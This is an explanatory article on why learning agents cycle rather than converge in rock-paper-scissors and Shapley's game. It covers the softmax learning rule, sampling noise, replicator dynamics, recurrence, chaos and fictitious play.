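# Cycling and non-convergence in multi-agent learning in cyclically dominant games, and the role of sampling noise

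## Cyclic dominance and how agents learn in repeated games

Cyclic dominance is a payoff structure in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no strategy is best against all the others. The standard example is rock-paper-scissors. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game* (Zhou, 2016) cites some written evidence suggesting that people in China played it in the Han Dynasty. Biologists and social scientists use the game as a model of competition. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) gives the examples of three competing strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, the mating strategies of side-blotched lizards, and a three-strategy public goods game, where players can pay into a common pot.

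The game-theoretic solution to rock-paper-scissors is to play each action one third of the time. When agents learn the game by adjusting to one another, their strategies often circle this solution instead of settling there. Whether this happens depends on the payoffs, how strongly the agents react, how much they remember, and how many of an opponent's moves they see before they adjust.

### The game and its equilibrium

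Two players choose rock, paper or scissors at the same time. The payoff is w for a win, −l for a loss and 0 for a tie, where w and l are both positive. The entries below are the payoffs to the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −l | w |
| **Paper** | w | 0 | −l |
| **Scissors** | −l | w | 0 |

The game is zero-sum if w = l. A decisive round gives the two players a higher total payoff than a tie if w > l, and a lower one if w < l. Adding the same constant to every entry doesn't change how the actions compare, so matrices that look different can describe the same game. For example, Zhou uses payoffs of a for a win, 1 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and subtracting 1 from each gives the table above with w = a − 1 and l = 1. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (Mobilia, 2009) fixes w at 1 and varies l.

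A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. Let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) be one player's probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, and y the opponent's. The three probabilities sum to one, so every mixed strategy is a point in a triangle called the strategy simplex. The corners are the pure strategies, and the centre is the strategy that plays each action with probability one third. Against an opponent who plays y, rock earns u₁ = w·y₃ − l·y₂ on average, paper earns u₂ = w·y₁ − l·y₃, and scissors earn u₃ = w·y₂ − l·y₁.

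A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If the opponent plays each action with probability one third, all three actions earn (w − l)/3, so changing strategy cannot help. Two players who both play this way, at the centre, are therefore in equilibrium.

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability one third. Suppose player Y never plays scissors. Paper then earns player X more than rock does, since it beats rock and ties with paper, so X drops rock. Without rock to face, Y earns more from scissors than from paper, so Y drops paper too and plays only rock. X then plays only paper, and Y's best reply is scissors, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction follows if Y leaves out rock or paper. So both players must use all three actions, and a player uses all three only if they earn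 the same, a rule that *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* sets out for mixed equilibria in general. The three payoffs always sum to w − l, so each must equal (w − l)/3. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences between one third and the opponent's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, this requires w·d₃ = l·d₂, w·d₁ = l·d₃ and w·d₂ = l·d₁. Combining the three equations gives d₁ = (w/l)³·d₁. If w and l differ, the only solution is d₁ = 0, which makes the other two differences zero as well. If w and l are equal, all three differences are equal, and since they sum to zero, each is zero.

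At equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but this does not prevent players from changing. When an opponent plays each action with probability one third, every strategy earns the same payoff. As Zhou notes, a player's strategy may therefore drift away from the centre, which then causes the others to adjust. The resulting dynamics depend on how they adjust.

### The learning rule

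Each player keeps a running score for each action, q₁, q₂ and q₃, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

xᵢ = exp(βqᵢ) / (exp(βq₁) + exp(βq₂) + exp(βq₃))

The parameter β is the response sensitivity. At β = 0 the player chooses at random regardless of the scores, and at very large β the player almost always picks the action with the top score. Doubling both payoffs has the same effect as doubling β.

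The scores change once every N rounds, by this rule:

q(new) = (1 − λ)·q + the average payoff the action would have earned over the last N observed moves

Here N is the batch size and λ is the memory loss, the fraction of each old score that the player forgets at every update. The scores are totals over the whole past when λ = 0 and depend only on the latest batch when λ = 1. For values in between, the weight of a batch is multiplied by 1 − λ at each update, so at λ = 0.01 a batch loses half its weight in 69 updates.

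Because the rule uses what each action would have earned, the player updates the scores of all three actions, including those it did not play. It can do this if it knows the payoffs and sees the opponent's moves. Galla (2009), in *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, studied rock-paper-scissors with this batch rule. Galla (2011), in *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, notes that the one-round version of the rule is a special case of experience-weighted attraction learning, a model from behavioural economics of how people learn in repeated games.

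We can work through one update by hand with w = l = 1, β = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and N = 10. The player starts with scores of 1 for rock, 0 for paper and −1 for scissors, which the softmax turns into probabilities of 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Over the next ten rounds, the opponent plays rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice.

- Rock would have won twice and lost three times, an average of −0.1. Its new score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8.
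- Paper would have won five times and lost twice, an average of 0.3. Its new score is 0.9 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.3.
- Scissors would have won three times and lost five times, an average of −0.2. Their new score is 0.9 × (−1) − 0.2 = −1.1.

The new probabilities are 0.462 for rock, 0.360 for paper and 0.179 for scissors. The player has shifted towards paper, the best reply to an opponent who seemed to favour rock.

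The opponent may not have favoured rock. Someone who plays each move with probability one third will produce a five-three-two split, in some order, in about a quarter of all batches of ten. The learner cannot tell such a chance split from a real preference, so it reacts to both in the same way. This random error in estimating a mixed strategy from N moves is called sampling noise, and its typical size falls as one over the square root of N. It can considerably change the learners' long-run behaviour.

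At batch size N = 1, the player updates after every round. At infinite N, the player knows the opponent's mixed strategy exactly and learning is deterministic. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011) point out in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* that real players are presumably close to N = 1, and they treat the sizes in between mostly as a theoretical device for connecting the two extremes. The rule also assumes that both players keep their probabilities fixed during a batch, which makes no difference at N = 1, where a batch is one round, but is a strong assumption at N = 1,000.

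### From the learning rule to the replicator equation

Let N grow without limit. The average payoff in the update becomes the expected payoff uᵢ. Because each xᵢ is proportional to exp(βqᵢ), the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities is β times the difference between their scores. Putting the update rule into this relation gives, for any two actions i and j,

new ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = (1 − λ)·ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) + β(uᵢ − uⱼ)

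So far nothing is approximate. One update changes the log-ratio by β(uᵢ − uⱼ) − λ·ln(xᵢ/xⱼ). When β and λ are small, each change is slight, and a smooth rate of change can replace the separate steps:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = β(uᵢ − uⱼ) − λ·ln(xᵢ/xⱼ)

Time t counts updates. Now multiply both sides by xⱼ and add up over all actions j. Since the probabilities always sum to one, their rates of change cancel in the sum, which leaves

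(dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ = β(uᵢ − ū) − λ(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ)

where ū = x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + x₃u₃ is the player's average payoff. With λ = 0, this is the replicator equation of evolutionary biology: an action's probability grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The factor β only sets the speed.

The last term, which is new, raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. For a player at (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), forgetting alone makes rock's probability fall at a proportional rate of 0.34λ, while paper's rises at 0.17λ and scissors' at 0.58λ. In *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield describe the whole equation as a balance between concentrating on the best action and returning to uniform choice. In this smooth version, λ and β affect the paths only through their ratio λ/β, as Galla notes in the 2011 paper. In the original rule,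 which updates in separate steps, the size of β also matters.

In *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, Sato and Crutchfield (2002) derived this equation for agents that know much less than the player in the worked example. Their agents respond to the rewards they receive and need not know that they are in a game. The derivation assumes that each agent acts many times between updates, so that it has a good estimate of each action's average reward.

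In most games, forgetting moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium, Galla's 2009 calculations showed learners defecting less as λ rose. Symmetric rock-paper-scissors is an exception because all three actions earn the same at the centre. Their scores therefore stay equal, and the centre remains a resting point at every λ and β, though learners may not reach it.

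### Two learners, or one large population

The replicator equation describes two situations. In biology, x usually stands for the make-up of a large population. Each animal has a fixed strategy, x₁ is the fraction that plays rock, and the animals meet at random. Payoffs therefore depend on x, with rock earning w·x₃ − l·x₂. The three fractions sum to one, so any two of them determine the state.

With two learners, x is one player's strategy and y is the other's. The payoffs that drive x depend on y and vice versa, so describing the state takes four numbers. If the players start with identical strategies and N is infinite, their strategies stay identical, and Galla uses this to reduce the two-player equations to those of one population. If their strategies differ, the state can move in directions that are not available in a single population.

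Hawk-Dove, a simpler game, shows how much this can matter. Two hawks fight and get −1/2 each, two doves share and get 1/2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 1 and the dove gets 0. Against an opponent who plays hawk with probability y, hawk earns 1/2 − y more than dove, so the mixed equilibrium is to play hawk half the time. If 60% of a single population are hawks, they do worse than doves and their share falls back towards one half. Suppose instead that two learners play each other, one playing hawk 60% of the time and the other 40%. The first does better with hawk and plays it more often, while the second does better with dove and plays hawk less often. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues found that without memory loss the pair typically ends with one pure hawk and one pure dove. Both settings have the same payoffs and mixed equilibrium, but the equilibrium is stable only in the population.

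### Stability, eigenvalues and closed orbits

An equilibrium is stable if play returns to it after a small deviation, and unstable if the deviation grows. To test this, mathematicians replace the equations near the equilibrium with a linear approximation. The resulting system has characteristic directions, each with an eigenvalue that determines how fast a deviation along that direction grows or shrinks.

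For two Hawk-Dove learners, the gap between their probabilities of playing hawk is one such direction, with eigenvalue β/4 − λ. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the eigenvalue is 0.015, so the gap widens by about 1.5% per update and the equilibrium is unstable. At λ = 0.03, the eigenvalue is −0.005, so the gap closes and forgetting makes the equilibrium stable.

Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, a ± ib, where i is the square root of −1. With such a pair, deviations from the equilibrium rotate. This happens when an increase in one quantity raises a second, which then lowers the first, as when more rock brings more paper and more paper brings less rock. The real part a gives the rate of growth or decay, and the imaginary part b gives the speed of rotation in radians per unit of time. With a = −0.01 and b = 0.1, a full turn takes 2π/0.1, or about 63 units of time, during which the distance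 from the equilibrium shrinks to 53% of what it was, so play spirals inwards. With a = +0.01, it would spiral outwards.

When agents learn in discrete steps, an eigenvalue is the factor by which each update multiplies a deviation from equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue, including complex ones, has an absolute value below 1. In the unstable Hawk-Dove case, the eigenvalue for the gap is 1.015.

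When the real part is exactly zero, the approximation cannot show whether the equilibrium is stable, and play may follow a closed orbit, a loop that returns to its starting point. Closed orbits can differ in how they respond to a push. A nudge to a frictionless pendulum makes its swing slightly larger or smaller for good. Its orbits are neutral, meaning that they form a continuous family and none attracts its neighbours. A clock's pendulum returns to one fixed width of swing after a nudge, because the mechanism makes up for friction. This is a stable limit cycle, an isolated loop that attracts nearby paths. Eigenvalues at the equilibrium describe only its immediate surroundings, so a stable equilibrium can coexist with a cycle further out.

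### Two meanings of convergence

When researchers write that a learning process "converges", they may be referring to the players' current strategies (the last iterate) or to the average of all their strategies so far (the time average).

Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, define last-iterate and average-iterate convergence in zero-sum games using the duality gap. This is the total amount the two players could gain if each switched to a best reply while the other kept its strategy. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current strategies goes to zero, and average-iterate convergence means the same for the averaged strategies. The paper also tracks the best iterate, the pair of strategies with the smallest gap so far.

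Suppose, for illustration, that w = l = 1 and both players cycle endlessly through (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), in that order. Against the first strategy, paper earns 1/4 and the strategy itself earns 0, so each player could gain 1/4 by switching and the gap is 1/2. By symmetry the gap is 1/2 at every step, for both the last iterate and the best iterate. The average strategies are exactly (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) after every third step, and their gap after T steps is at most 1/(2T). After 100 steps, the gap is at most 0.005 for the average strategies but still 1/2 for the strategies in use.

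Older theory mostly concerns the time average of play. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this average converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games if both players use a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does about as well per round as the best single action in hindsight. The paper's leading example, multiplicative weights update, is the learning rule above with λ = 0 and infinite N. Research has since shifted towards the last iterate, meaning the players' current strategies.

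Whether the average strategy or the current one matters depends on the use. A program that computes an equilibrium can discard the individual strategies and return their average. But agents that play each other use their current strategies, and an opponent who can see the current mix can exploit it no matter how close the average of past strategies is to equilibrium.

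## Why learners circle the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors

Learners can circle the equilibrium even if they know each other's mixed strategies exactly (infinite N) and have no memory loss (λ = 0). In the smooth version of the learning rule, their probabilities then follow the replicator equation, dxᵢ/dt = βxᵢ(uᵢ − ū).

### A distance that never changes

Start with two learners who have the same strategy x, which is equivalent to one large population, and let w = l. As a measure of how far they are from the equilibrium, Galla uses the quantity

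H = −ln(x₁x₂x₃) − 3 ln 3

H is zero at the centre of the strategy simplex, positive everywhere else, and grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. It equals three times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the equilibrium and the strategy, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

To see how H changes over time, note that −ln xᵢ changes at the rate −β(uᵢ − ū). Adding this up over the three actions gives

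dH/dt = β(3ū − u₁ − u₂ − u₃)

When w = l, the three payoffs sum to zero. The average payoff ū is also zero, because two players with the same strategy win and lose equally often. So dH/dt = 0, and H stays constant.

The curves of constant H are nested loops around the centre. None of them contains a rest point, so play follows its loop back to where it began. For example, learners who start at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) have H = 0.170. Their probability of playing rock falls to 0.191, when paper and scissors are both at 0.405, and later climbs back to 1/2. A small push moves the learners to a neighbouring loop, where they stay, so these orbits are neutral.

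The time average of such an orbit is exactly the equilibrium. After one full turn, ln xᵢ returns to its starting value, so uᵢ − ū averages zero over the turn and all three actions earn the same on average. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities, the three actions must also earn the same against the opponent's average strategy, which is possible only if that strategy plays each action with probability one third.

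### When wins and losses differ

If w and l differ, the three payoffs sum to w − l and the average payoff is (w − l)(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁). Substituting these into the formula for dH/dt gives

dH/dt = (3/2)β(l − w)·[(x₁ − 1/3)² + (x₂ − 1/3)² + (x₃ − 1/3)²]

The bracket is positive everywhere except at the centre. So if w > l and the population starts with all three actions in use, H falls until the population reaches the equilibrium. If w < l, H rises without limit and the population moves out to the boundary.

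The eigenvalues at the centre show how fast this happens. Let d₁ and d₂ be small deviations of rock and paper from one third; the deviation of scissors is then −d₁ − d₂. To first order, the average payoff does not change near the centre, and the replicator equation becomes

- d₁ changes at the rate (β/3)·[−w·d₁ − (w + l)·d₂]
- d₂ changes at the rate (β/3)·[(w + l)·d₁ + l·d₂]

The sum of the two eigenvalues is the sum of the diagonal coefficients, β(l − w)/3. Their product is the determinant, β²(w² + wl + l²)/9. Solving for the two gives

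β·[(l − w)/6 ± i√3(w + l)/6]

The imaginary part is never zero, so play always rotates around the centre. It also spirals inwards when w > l and outwards when w < l. With w = 1.2 and l = 1, each full rotation reduces the distance from the centre to 72% of its previous value. With the two values swapped, each rotation increases the distance by 39%. When w = l, the real part is zero and the orbits are the neutral loops described above.

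The outward spiral leads to a heteroclinic cycle, a loop along the edges of the simplex that joins the three pure strategies. Near the rock corner, paper earns w and scissors lose l, so while paper is rare, its share grows at the proportional rate βw and the share of scissors shrinks at the rate βl. If the population arrives with a tiny share s of paper, paper takes a time of ln(1/s)/(βw) to become common, and scissors shrink to roughly s^(l/w) in that time. The population then moves to the paper corner and stays there until scissors recover from this much smaller share, so each stay is about l/w times as long as the previous one. With l = 1.2, w = 1 and β = 0.1, a stay of 46 updates is followed by stays of about 55, 66 and 80, and the tenth stay after the first lasts about 285.

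The time average does not converge when each stay near a corner is 1.2 times as long as the one before. The latest stay always makes up about a sixth of all the time so far, so the running average keeps moving towards whichever corner the population is visiting.

Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models politics with a heteroclinic cycle of this kind. Defenders of democratic institutions beat those who disrupt the institutions, a public that dislikes confrontation displaces the defenders, and disruptors then return. Topaz notes that the equations are limited because a strategy can become arbitrarily rare in them without disappearing, whereas in a finite population the last person using it can switch to another.

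### Two learners with different strategies

These results assumed identical learners. If the two players start with different strategies, X's deviation near the centre changes as a function of Y's, by the same pair of equations as above, and Y's changes as a function of X's.

Adding the two players' equations shows that the sum of their deviations follows the single-population equations, with eigenvalues β[(l − w)/6 ± i√3(w + l)/6]. Subtracting them shows that the gap between the players follows the same equations with the opposite sign, so its eigenvalues have real part −β(l − w)/6. Whenever w and l differ, one of the two real parts is positive, so the equilibrium is unstable.

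With w = 1.2, l = 1 and β = 0.1, a single population spirals in to the centre. Two learners with identical strategies do the same, but any gap between their strategies grows by a third of a percent per update and doubles about every 208 updates. A gap of 0.001 reaches 0.1 after roughly 1,400 updates. The two learners therefore converge only if their strategies start out exactly equal and stay equal, which would not happen with finite samples.

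How often the players tie explains the difference. If p is the probability of a tie, the sum of the two players' distances changes at the rate

d/dt [H(x) + H(y)] = β(w − l)(1 − 3p)

Two players with the same strategy tie at least a third of the time, so when w > l the right-hand side is never positive. Players with different strategies may tie less often than that. For example, at x = (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and y = (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), they tie with probability p = 0.33, so the total distance from equilibrium rises if w > l.

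### Recurrence in zero-sum games

When w = l, the right-hand side is zero whatever the players' strategies, so H(x) + H(y) stays constant. One learner may move away from the centre while the other moves towards it, but neither can reach the boundary.

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proved a general version of this result in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017). They studied "follow the regularized leader", a family of rules in which each player chooses the strategy with the highest total past payoff minus a penalty for concentrating on few actions. An entropy penalty gives softmax learning, and a quadratic penalty gives a form of gradient learning. They showed that in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path is recurrent, meaning that it returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely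 often.

The proof has three parts:

1. The state is described by differences between the scores of a player's actions. A player's own payoffs do not depend on that player's own strategy, so the motion neither compresses nor expands volume: a cloud of starting points keeps its size as it moves and cannot shrink to a point.
2. A generalization of H(x) + H(y) stays constant, which keeps the score differences within bounds.
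3. A theorem that Poincaré proved in 1890, in his study of three bodies moving under gravity, states that motion which preserves volume and stays within bounds must be recurrent.

The first part doesn't need a zero-sum game. It explains why the real parts for two learners came in pairs of opposite sign, since contraction in one direction has to come with expansion in another if volume stays the same. The second part needs a game that is zero-sum or becomes zero-sum after rescaling each player's payoffs. Otherwise, the paths may escape to the boundary.

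Mertikopoulos and colleagues also showed that recurrence still holds when the two players use different penalties, and when many players meet in a network of zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses all the actions, play drops the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycles among the rest, and it converges only if the game has a single equilibrium in pure strategies.

A recurrent learner still does well on average. The replicator equation implies that ln xⱼ(T) − ln xⱼ(0) equals β times the difference between the total payoff action j would have earned up to time T and the player's actual total. Since ln xⱼ(T) cannot exceed zero, that difference is at most ln(1/xⱼ(0))/β, whatever the opponent does. Over 1,000 updates, a learner who starts at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with β = 0.1 earns at most 0.014 less per update than the best single action would have. In a zero-sum game, the duality gap of the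 time-averaged strategies is the sum of the two players' shortfalls, here at most 0.028, even though the current strategies are no closer to equilibrium than at the start.

### Chaos when ties pay unequally

The state of a single population in rock-paper-scissors has two dimensions, and a path that stays on a loop can only go around it. The joint state of two learners has four dimensions. Fixing H(x) + H(y) still leaves three, which is enough for chaos, where tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially.

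Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in rock-paper-scissors by changing the tie payoffs. A win pays 1 and a loss −1, but a tie pays εx to one player and εy to the other. Their example is two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, with an audience that prefers sports to news, news to drama and drama to sports. If both show the same kind of programme, the broadcaster with the better one gets more viewers. The game is still zero-sum when εx = −εy = ε. Subtracting each player's tie payoff from that player's whole matrix then gives the familiar form, in which a tie pays 0, a win w and a loss −l. The first player has w = 1 − ε and l = 1 + ε, and the second has w = 1 + ε and l = 1 − ε.

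They simulated the replicator equations with β = 1. One learner started at (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), and the other at (0.5, 0.01k, 0.5 − 0.01k) for k from 1 to 25. They estimated Lyapunov exponents for the first five of these starting points. These exponents measure the average rate at which neighbouring paths separate, and a clearly positive one indicates chaos.

| Tie payoff ε | Chaotic starts among the first five | Largest exponent |
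|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | zero, within numerical error |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.049 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.062 |

At an exponent of 0.049, the distance between two neighbouring paths grows tenfold about every 47 units of time. When ε was zero, the paths were regular combinations of repeating motions. When ε was above zero, some starting points still gave regular orbits, but these ran arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, so an observer cannot tell in advance which type a given starting point will produce.

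Although the learners' paths are chaotic, they are recurrent and stay at a constant distance from equilibrium. As *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025) explains, the chaos therefore does not lower the average payoff, unlike the chaos in that paper's own model, where learners with fixed step sizes do worse than at equilibrium. Payoffs do vary more from round to round than at equilibrium, and Sato and colleagues note that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium. They also suggest that chaos may protect the learners, because an opponent who can extrapolate could exploit a regular cycle but would find a chaotic one hard to predict.

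Outside the zero-sum case, their learners went to the boundary. With εx = −0.1 and εy = 0.05, wins outweigh losses on average, which would draw a single population to the centre. The two learners instead approached a heteroclinic cycle, staying steadily longer near each successive saddle point. With εx = 0.1 and εy = −0.05, the lengths of the stays varied irregularly.

Some restrictions on a game rule out chaos. Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, considered connected games in which every player has two actions and at most one other player affects each player's payoffs. They proved that under smooth follow-the-regularized-leader learning, long-run play in these games is as simple as motion in a plane. It may settle or cycle, but there is no chaotic attractor. This holds for any number of players and any payoffs, including every game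 with two players and two actions. Adding a third action is enough to allow chaos, as the rock-paper-scissors example of Sato and colleagues shows. In an extended version, *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) kept the two actions but let more than one opponent affect a player. One such game produced motion on a doughnut-shaped surface, and another produced chaos.

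These theorems assume that learners have perfect memory. When scores decay, volume is no longer preserved. Sato and Crutchfield found that learning can settle on limit cycles or chaotic attractors in this case. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) studied games with random payoffs and very many actions. They found that the range of parameters for which learning converges to a stable point shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

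### Finite steps push learners outwards

All of the results so far use the smooth equation, but the learning rule itself updates in separate steps. Let w = l = 1. One update adds β times the change from the smooth equation to the existing deviation, after forgetting has shrunk that deviation by the factor 1 − λ. The eigenvalues of the update at the centre are therefore

(1 − λ) ± iβ/√3

Galla derived these for identical learners, and they hold for different ones as well, because when w = l the sum and the gap follow equations with the same eigenvalues. The equilibrium is stable if their absolute value is below 1, which requires (1 − λ)² + β²/3 < 1, or

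λ > 1 − √(1 − β²/3)

This can never hold without forgetting. Every update then multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + β²/3), so learners spiral outwards, whereas in the smooth equation they would follow a closed loop.

| Response sensitivity β | Updates per turn | Growth in distance per turn | Memory loss needed for stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,088 | 2% | 0.000017 |
| 0.1 | 109 | 20% | 0.00167 |
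| 0.5 | 22 | 145% | 0.043 |
| 1 | 12 | 462% | 0.184 |

Smaller steps reduce the growth of the spiral per turn roughly in proportion, but don't remove it. Near the centre, the closed orbits of the smooth equation describe the learning well for a few turns at β = 0.1 and for a few dozen at β = 0.01. The forgetting rate λ has to exceed about β²/6 to stop the spiral. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, learners converge under the smooth equation but move away from the equilibrium under the actual rule.

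Finite steps can also make the centre unstable when the payoffs favour convergence. For identical learners with w > l and no forgetting, the same calculation shows that the centre is stable only if β < 3(w − l)/(w² + wl + l²). With w = 1.2 and l = 1, the limit is 0.165. Learners who react more strongly than this spiral outwards, although they would spiral inwards under the smooth equation.

The reason is geometric. If you walk round a circle of radius 10 metres in one-metre steps, each at right angles to the line between you and the centre, your first step leaves you √(100 + 1), or about 10.05, metres from the centre, and every later step takes you further out. You would stay on the circle only if your steps were infinitely short.

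The learners do the same thing when we describe them by their scores instead of their probabilities. Write sᵢ = βqᵢ, and let the scores sum to zero, as they always do when w = l if they start that way. Then

H = 3 ln(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)) − 3 ln 3

*Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) describes the smooth motion as a flow always at right angles to the gradient of an energy function like this one, the direction in which the energy rises fastest. The flow therefore follows a curve of constant H. An update instead moves the scores in a straight line along the tangent to that curve. As Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) review in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, the energy is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, so such a step can never lower it.

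The increase can be worked out exactly for identical learners. One update raises H by

3 ln(x₁·exp(βu₁) + x₂·exp(βu₂) + x₃·exp(βu₃))

For small β, H increases in each update by about (3/2)β² times the variance of the payoffs across the player's actions. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), rock earns 0, paper 1/4 and scissors −1/4, so with β = 0.1, H rises from 0.1699 to 0.1704 in one update. The variance is zero only if all the actions the player uses earn the same. Inside the simplex this happens only at the equilibrium, so H rises at every other mixed strategy there.

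*Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (Cheung, 2018) uses this to prove that learners who use multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium go to the boundary unless they start at an equilibrium. The result holds for any constant step size up to 1/4 when payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If H stayed below some limit, play would remain in a region that excludes both the boundary and the equilibrium. The variance has a positive minimum in that region, so H would rise by at least a fixed amount at every update and eventually pass the limit, which is a contradiction.

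Play that approaches the boundary can keep returning from it. Cheung showed that if a two-player game has a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities fall below any given level and then recover above a fixed level, infinitely often. In Galla's simulations of rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1 and λ = 0, H rises steadily until play takes place mostly at the edges of the simplex. Finite batches speed up the drift toward the boundary.

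Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, independently proved that the KL divergence from a fully mixed equilibrium never falls. Their result extends to players with different step sizes, to other regularized learning rules and to networks of players. It also covers step sizes that shrink over time, but the outcome depends on how fast they shrink. In rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1, an update by identical learners raises H by at most (3/2)β². If β falls in proportion to 1/t, these increases add up to a finite total, so the learners never reach the boundary. They keep circling the equilibrium ever more slowly, at least as far from it as they started.

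The effect of finite steps on the time average is less settled. The usual regret bound for multiplicative weights with a constant step size includes a term proportional to the step size that does not shrink with time, so it only guarantees that the average ends up near the equilibrium. For gradient learning, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved a stronger result in rock-paper-scissors games with any number of actions. If both players start with the same strategy and use a large enough constant step size, their total regret after T rounds grows only as √T for almost every starting strategy. The gap of their average strategies therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof relies on the large steps, which make play cycle through the actions in a regular order and make the energy grow predictably.

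## Shapley's game and the general limits on convergence

Learners who circle the equilibrium of a zero-sum game still play it on average. In other games even the average can fail to converge, as Shapley (1964) showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*. He studied fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the action that would have earned the most against all of the opponent's past moves. This is the softmax learning rule with λ = 0 and infinite β. Each player's current strategy is a single action, so one observed move fully reveals it and there is no sampling noise.

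Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies of play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Miyasawa proved the same in 1961 for games with two actions per player. Shapley recounts an earlier conjecture that the frequencies would converge in all games, and he refuted it with a game that has three actions per player.

### The six-step cycle

Shapley's numerical example is rock-paper-scissors with different labels. The payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a tie or a loss, so w = 1 and l = 0. The only equilibrium is still to play each action one third of the time, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1/3 per round.

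Suppose X has just switched to rock while Y is playing scissors. X wins every round and has no reason to change. Y would have won with paper, so Y's score for paper rises by 1 per round until it overtakes the score for scissors, and Y switches. Now Y wins every round until X's score for scissors overtakes that for rock. The loser always switches to the action that beats the winner's, so the players cycle through all six decisive outcomes and never tie.

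| Run | X plays | Y plays | Winner | Rounds | Next switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | X | 4 | Y to paper |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | Y | 6 | X to scissors |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | X | 9 | Y to rock |
| 4 | Scissors | Rock | Y | 13 | X to paper |
| 5 | Paper | Rock | X | 19 | Y to scissors |
| 6 | Paper | Scissors | Y | 28 | X to rock |
| 7 | Rock | Scissors | X | 41 | Y to paper |

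Apart from rounding to whole rounds, each run is as long as the previous run plus the run three places back. For example, when X switches to scissors at the start of run 3, rock and scissors have equal scores, both 4 points ahead of paper because of run 1. Scissors gain another 9 points during run 3. In run 4, Y plays rock and paper gains 1 point per round, so paper needs 9 + 4 = 13 rounds to catch up. If the lengths grow by a constant factor θ, then θ³ = θ² + 1, which gives θ = 1.466. A full lap takes 9.9 times as long as the one before.

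Because of this growth, the latest run always makes up about 32% of all the rounds so far, and the frequencies of play never settle. When X stops playing paper, X's overall frequencies are about 59% paper, 28% scissors and 13% rock. When X later stops playing rock, rock has the 59% share. Each player's frequencies approach a triangle around the equilibrium and keep moving along its sides. Together, the two players' frequencies trace a hexagon known as the Shapley polygon.

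Shapley also proved that the result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. He fixed which reply is best, middle and worst against each opposing action, and let the payoffs vary. Each player has a ratio for each opposing action, equal to the difference between the best and worst payoffs divided by the difference between the best and middle payoffs. From one lap to the next, a run grows by at least a factor equal to the product of these six ratios. If a win pays 2, a loss 1 and a tie 0, each ratio is 2, so the runs grow at least 64-fold per lap. The proof also works if the players move alternately, and for any way of breaking ties between scores.

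The starting point affects whether play converges. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, started the players with random mixed strategies and found that play converged to equilibrium about a third of the time in one game of Shapley's class. A likely reason is that the players sometimes switch in the same round and then move in step, like the identical learners who spiral inwards when w > l.

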